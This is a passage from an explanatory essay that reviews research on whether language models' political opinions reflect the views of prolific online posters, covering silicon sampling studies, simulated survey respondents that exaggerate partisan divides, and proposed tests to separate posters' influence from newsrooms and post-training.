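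The results also don't show who wrote the left-leaning text, because the researchers counted documents rather than authors. When they sorted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet, without using the classifier, they again found more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in the data for Olmo 3 and Falcon2. Newsrooms must therefore account for part of the lean. The most prolific American tweeters in Pew's 2020 study were mostly Democrats, so prolific posters would also make a corpus lean left.

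The study also had no survey of the public for comparison. If most people like the idea of free childcare, a model's answers supporting it express an ordinary opinion, regardless of where the model learned it.

### Silicon samples

Asking a model for its default opinion doesn't specify which kinds of writers it should draw on. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to choose them. They gave GPT-3, which was a base model at the time, a short first-person description of a real survey respondent, with details such as race, age, party and interest in politics, and had it complete a sentence about how that person voted. They did this for thousands of respondents and called the resulting set of simulated people a silicon sample.

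The idea is easiest to see in the formula for the overall share of votes. If V is a vote and B is a person's background, then

$$P(V) \;=\; \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

In a training corpus, the mix of backgrounds, P(B), gives more weight to people who write more. Silicon sampling replaces this mix with one from a representative survey. It doesn't change P(V | B), the model's estimate of how people with a given background vote, so, as Argyle and colleagues state, the method works only if the model is right about each group.

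The condition fails if people who post differ from people with the same background who don't. Suppose half of a town's women over 60 oppose closing the high street to cars, but 80% of those who write about it are opposed. A silicon sample could contain the right number of women over 60 and still put their opposition at 80%.

GPT-3 predicted survey participants' votes well. For the 2012 election, it gave them an average probability of 39.1% of voting for the Republican candidate, Mitt Romney, and 40.4% said they had. For Donald Trump, the average was 43.2% in 2016, when 47.7% said they had voted for him, and 47.2% in 2020, when 41.2% said so. The errors don't consistently favour one party. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included how people voted in 2020.

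Another experiment by Argyle and colleagues tests whether a base model expresses strong views too often. They had GPT-3, again in the role of real survey respondents, list four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and mixed its lists with those the respondents had written. The 2,873 people who rated the lists judged 41.0% of GPT-3's extreme, compared with 39.8% of the human ones, and couldn't tell which lists GPT-3 had written.

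The human lists came from people who had answered a survey, whether or not they ever posted. If GPT-3 had learned to write about politics like a heavy political poster, its lists should have looked more extreme than the human ones. They did not, which is decent evidence against the prediction. However, four words leave little room for a rant, and a prompt that resembles a questionnaire may lead a model to imitate questionnaire answers. The same model might have written very differently in a comment under a news article.

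### Simulated partisans

Later studies found more problems with simulated people. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had the post-trained model behind ChatGPT play each of 7,530 real survey participants 30 times and rate social and political groups on the feeling thermometer that Törnberg used. The average ratings were close to the human averages, but the simulated ratings varied less than people's did. The researchers also estimated how ratings depend on characteristics such as age and education. Of the estimates from the simulated ratings, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

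The paper's supplement, *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), has a section on "exaggerated extremism" in the answers to an early version of the prompt. One would expect a model that had learned about partisans from the people who post most about politics to overstate how much the parties dislike each other. But Bisbee and colleagues found that small changes in wording altered the distribution of answers, so some of the extremism may come from the prompt.

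Newer models still have this problem. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested three models released that year, Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1-Sol, in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They told the model each survey respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, then asked it the questions that person had been asked. The table gives their results for a survey on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A score of 1 would mean that the simulated public matched the real one.

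| Simulated public divided by real public | Qwen3.8 | Gemma 4 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between answers on different subjects | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Share of the variation in answers that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The two open models made the same kinds of errors on two other surveys. In every case, they placed the parties too far apart, made members of the same party too similar, and made a person's answer on one subject predict their answers on others too well.

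Real people are less consistent than the simulated public. Political scientists have long found that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that mainly those who follow politics closely hold a full set of liberal or conservative positions. Bang and colleagues write that the simulated public answers "like a population of ideologues". Of all the results on models, this one most closely matches what the prolific-poster hypothesis predicts.

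This pattern would also appear if a model represented each party's opinions accurately but always gave the most common answer. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a law. The model would show every Democrat supporting it and every Republican opposing it. The gap between the parties would grow from 40 points to 100, and disagreement within each party would disappear, even if every writer in the training data had contributed the same amount. Real models are not quite that extreme, but a weaker form of this tendency would be enough to produce Bang and colleagues' figures.

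All three models had been through post-training, which seems to encourage this kind of concentration. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme by every measure, but it answered all of a person's questions in one reply, while the other two answered them separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made it more consistent.

The prompts named each person's party, and models may well react too strongly to a label like "Republican", since they can overreact to news stories in a prompt. Bang and colleagues also tested how simulated people respond to stories that present an issue in a particular way. Such stories moved real people's opinions on the issue by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, but moved the opinions of Qwen's simulated people by 0.64.

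What people write about their opponents may also affect the opinions models express. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) draws on surveys in which American partisans overestimated how willing the other side was to undermine democracy and how extreme the other side's view of them was. A model asked to play a Republican has learned both from text by Republicans and from what Democrats write about them. It could therefore pick up an exaggerated picture of both parties even from ordinary writers who don't post often.

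In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff asked the same questions of 2,000 American adults and a matching set of simulated ones. The simulated answers failed to reproduce human patterns on non-political subjects as well as political ones. Morris and Leff published the report with Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has a commercial interest in this result. If the result holds, partisan posters can't fully explain the mismatch, because they have no obvious reason to distort answers about everyday matters.

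### People who seldom talk about politics

A model may be accurate on average and still be wrong about people whose opinions rarely appear online. Argyle and colleagues reported how often GPT-3 correctly predicted votes in different groups, including people who said they didn't discuss politics with family and friends.

| Survey participants | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High interest in politics | 90% | 93% | 92% |
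| Low interest in politics | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| Discuss politics | 87% | 88% | 90% |
| Don't discuss politics | 82% | 79% | 79% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Independents who lean to neither party | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3 was worse at predicting the votes of people who paid little attention to politics or didn't talk about it, and it did hardly better than chance with independents in 2020. These people presumably also seldom post about politics. But their votes are hard to predict by any method, because they lack the strong party loyalty that shows how, for example, a committed Republican will probably vote. An independent with little interest in either candidate offers almost no basis for a prediction, and Argyle and colleagues make the same point about independents.

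A fair test would compare the model with a forecast that doesn't depend on online text. Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025), in *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias*, ran such a comparison on yes-or-no questions from the World Values Survey. The best models they tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predicted 71% of people's answers correctly. A conventional statistical method matched them after training on 1% of the survey, or about 940 people, and reached 75% with nearly all of it. The test used one mixed sample of 384 people. Repeating it separately for people who discuss politics and those who don't would show whether models are especially bad at predicting the answers of those who don't.

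Sinacola and colleagues broke down the accuracy of some smaller models by region. It was 67.6% for Europeans but 54% for people in the Middle East, barely above guessing, so the condition for silicon sampling fails for some groups. Missing text can explain at most part of this. When the researchers used a version of one model with most of its safety restrictions removed, accuracy for Southeast Asians rose from 52.0% to 59.4%, so the original model seems to have contained some information about this group that post-training kept out of its answers. The improvement was smaller in a newer version of the same model. The researchers work for a company, and the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

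Peng and Yang (2025) review such research in *Recalibrating the Compass* and conclude that models simulate opinion well when people discuss an issue widely online and the prompt gives enough background. For less popular subjects, a model has less text to learn from, and a few people may have written most of it.

Researchers can simulate quiet people better by telling the model more about them. Bang and colleagues gave each simulated person a level of interest in politics, some personal values and, for those with less interest, specific subjects on which they disagreed with their party. They also adjusted the answers to match published survey totals for each party. For the two open models, these steps brought the correlations between opinions on different subjects much closer to those of real people. For GPT-6.1-Sol, some simpler methods did better than this one when they used the same party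 totals.

Simpler remedies tended to replace one error with another. Telling a model that real people often hold mixed views made its answers vary more, but some of the added variation was random. When an earlier survey asked real people the same questions ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers changed sides. With the usual remedies, Qwen's simulated people changed sides 15% to 18% of the time. In the surveys that Bang and colleagues used, people with weak party ties were as consistent over time as strong partisans, so random answers are a poor imitation of people who rarely post.

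These results show that a model can play someone with an unusual mix of opinions if the prompt describes the mix. They don't show that the models had already learned what people who rarely post think, because the improvement came from survey totals and assumptions based on political science, both of which the researchers supplied.

Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, corrected more directly for heavy political posters. Before the 2024 American presidential election, he had GPT-4o read individual X users' recent posts and estimate how each user would vote. People who talk about politics on X are unusually attentive and more likely to vote, so he devoted half of his search to trending topics, hoping to find more typical users. He then weighted the results to match the population. With his final poll of 1,054 users, he correctly predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.).

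This is encouraging, although the prompts also included how each state voted in 2020, which is a strong clue to its 2024 vote. Cerina's method works because he knows which user wrote each post and can decide how many users of each type to include. Developers can't make the same correction to a corpus that no longer contains the writers' names. People who never post are also missing from his sample, so the method has to assume that they vote like similar people who post.

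### Hostility and changes over time

Multiple-choice answers don't show how hostile a model would sound on a forum. Kang and her colleagues found that base models' replies on Reddit closely resembled human ones, so a base model probably reproduces much of a forum's tone. But the hypothesis is more specifically that the model will match the average comment rather than the average commenter.

Naver News would be a good place to test whether a model's opinions resemble those of frequent posters. By a rough calculation from Kim and Noh's figures, about 9.7% of comments there are hateful, or 6.4% if every commenter counts equally. Researchers could take a base model trained on Korean news comments, show it only an article, have it write the first comment, and run the same classifier on the results. About 2,000 generated comments would be enough to tell 9.7% from 6.4%.

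Changes over time are harder to interpret. The corpora Ceron and colleagues studied date from different years, so comparing them gives a hint. Pythia's corpus, published in 2020, had 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Falcon2's, from 2023, had 2.3, and Olmo 3's, which includes pages saved as late as December 2024, had 1.8. The decline is consistent with the shift among people who post about politics on Twitter/X. But it is very weak evidence of a trend, because there are only three corpora, they came from different sources and were filtered differently, and Olmo 3's contains many older pages.

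Comparing old and new versions of a commercial chatbot would be even less reliable. Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same prompt in April and July 2023 and got a significantly different distribution of answers, which they attribute to changes in the model. The people who post online can't have changed much in three months, so a developer's update can evidently change a model's opinions faster than its sources change.

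### Separating posters from other influences

These studies measure models' opinions without data on how often the writers of the training text posted, so none of them can isolate the influence of prolific posters, though several other tests could.

Researchers could test whether models' opinions resemble those of frequent posters by using surveys that ask people how often they post about politics, such as the American National Election Studies. They could take people of the same age, education, party and interest in politics, and check whether a base model's answers are closer to those of frequent posters or of people who never post. Matching people this way would largely remove the effect of internet users being different from the general public, and using a base model would remove the effect of post-training. It would also help to compare the full distribution of answers, since a model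 that always gives the most common answer will look partisan in any case.

Newsrooms are easier to rule out as the source of a model's opinions when they lean in a different direction from prolific posters. In 2024, political posts on Twitter/X leaned Republican, although the site's users leaned slightly Democratic. If a model trained further on that year's political posts moved to the right, while a copy trained on one post per user moved slightly to the left, the difference would have to come from how much each person wrote. The mix of users couldn't explain it, and neither could newspapers, since both copies would start as the same model.

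The strongest evidence might come from a topic few people write about. Suppose one person wrote a fifth of everything online about an old dispute in a gaming community and held an opinion about it that nobody else shared. Suppose also that newspapers never covered the dispute and that the people who rated the model's answers had never heard of it. If a base model gave that opinion about a fifth of the time when asked to continue a discussion of the dispute, the opinion would almost certainly have come from that person's posts.
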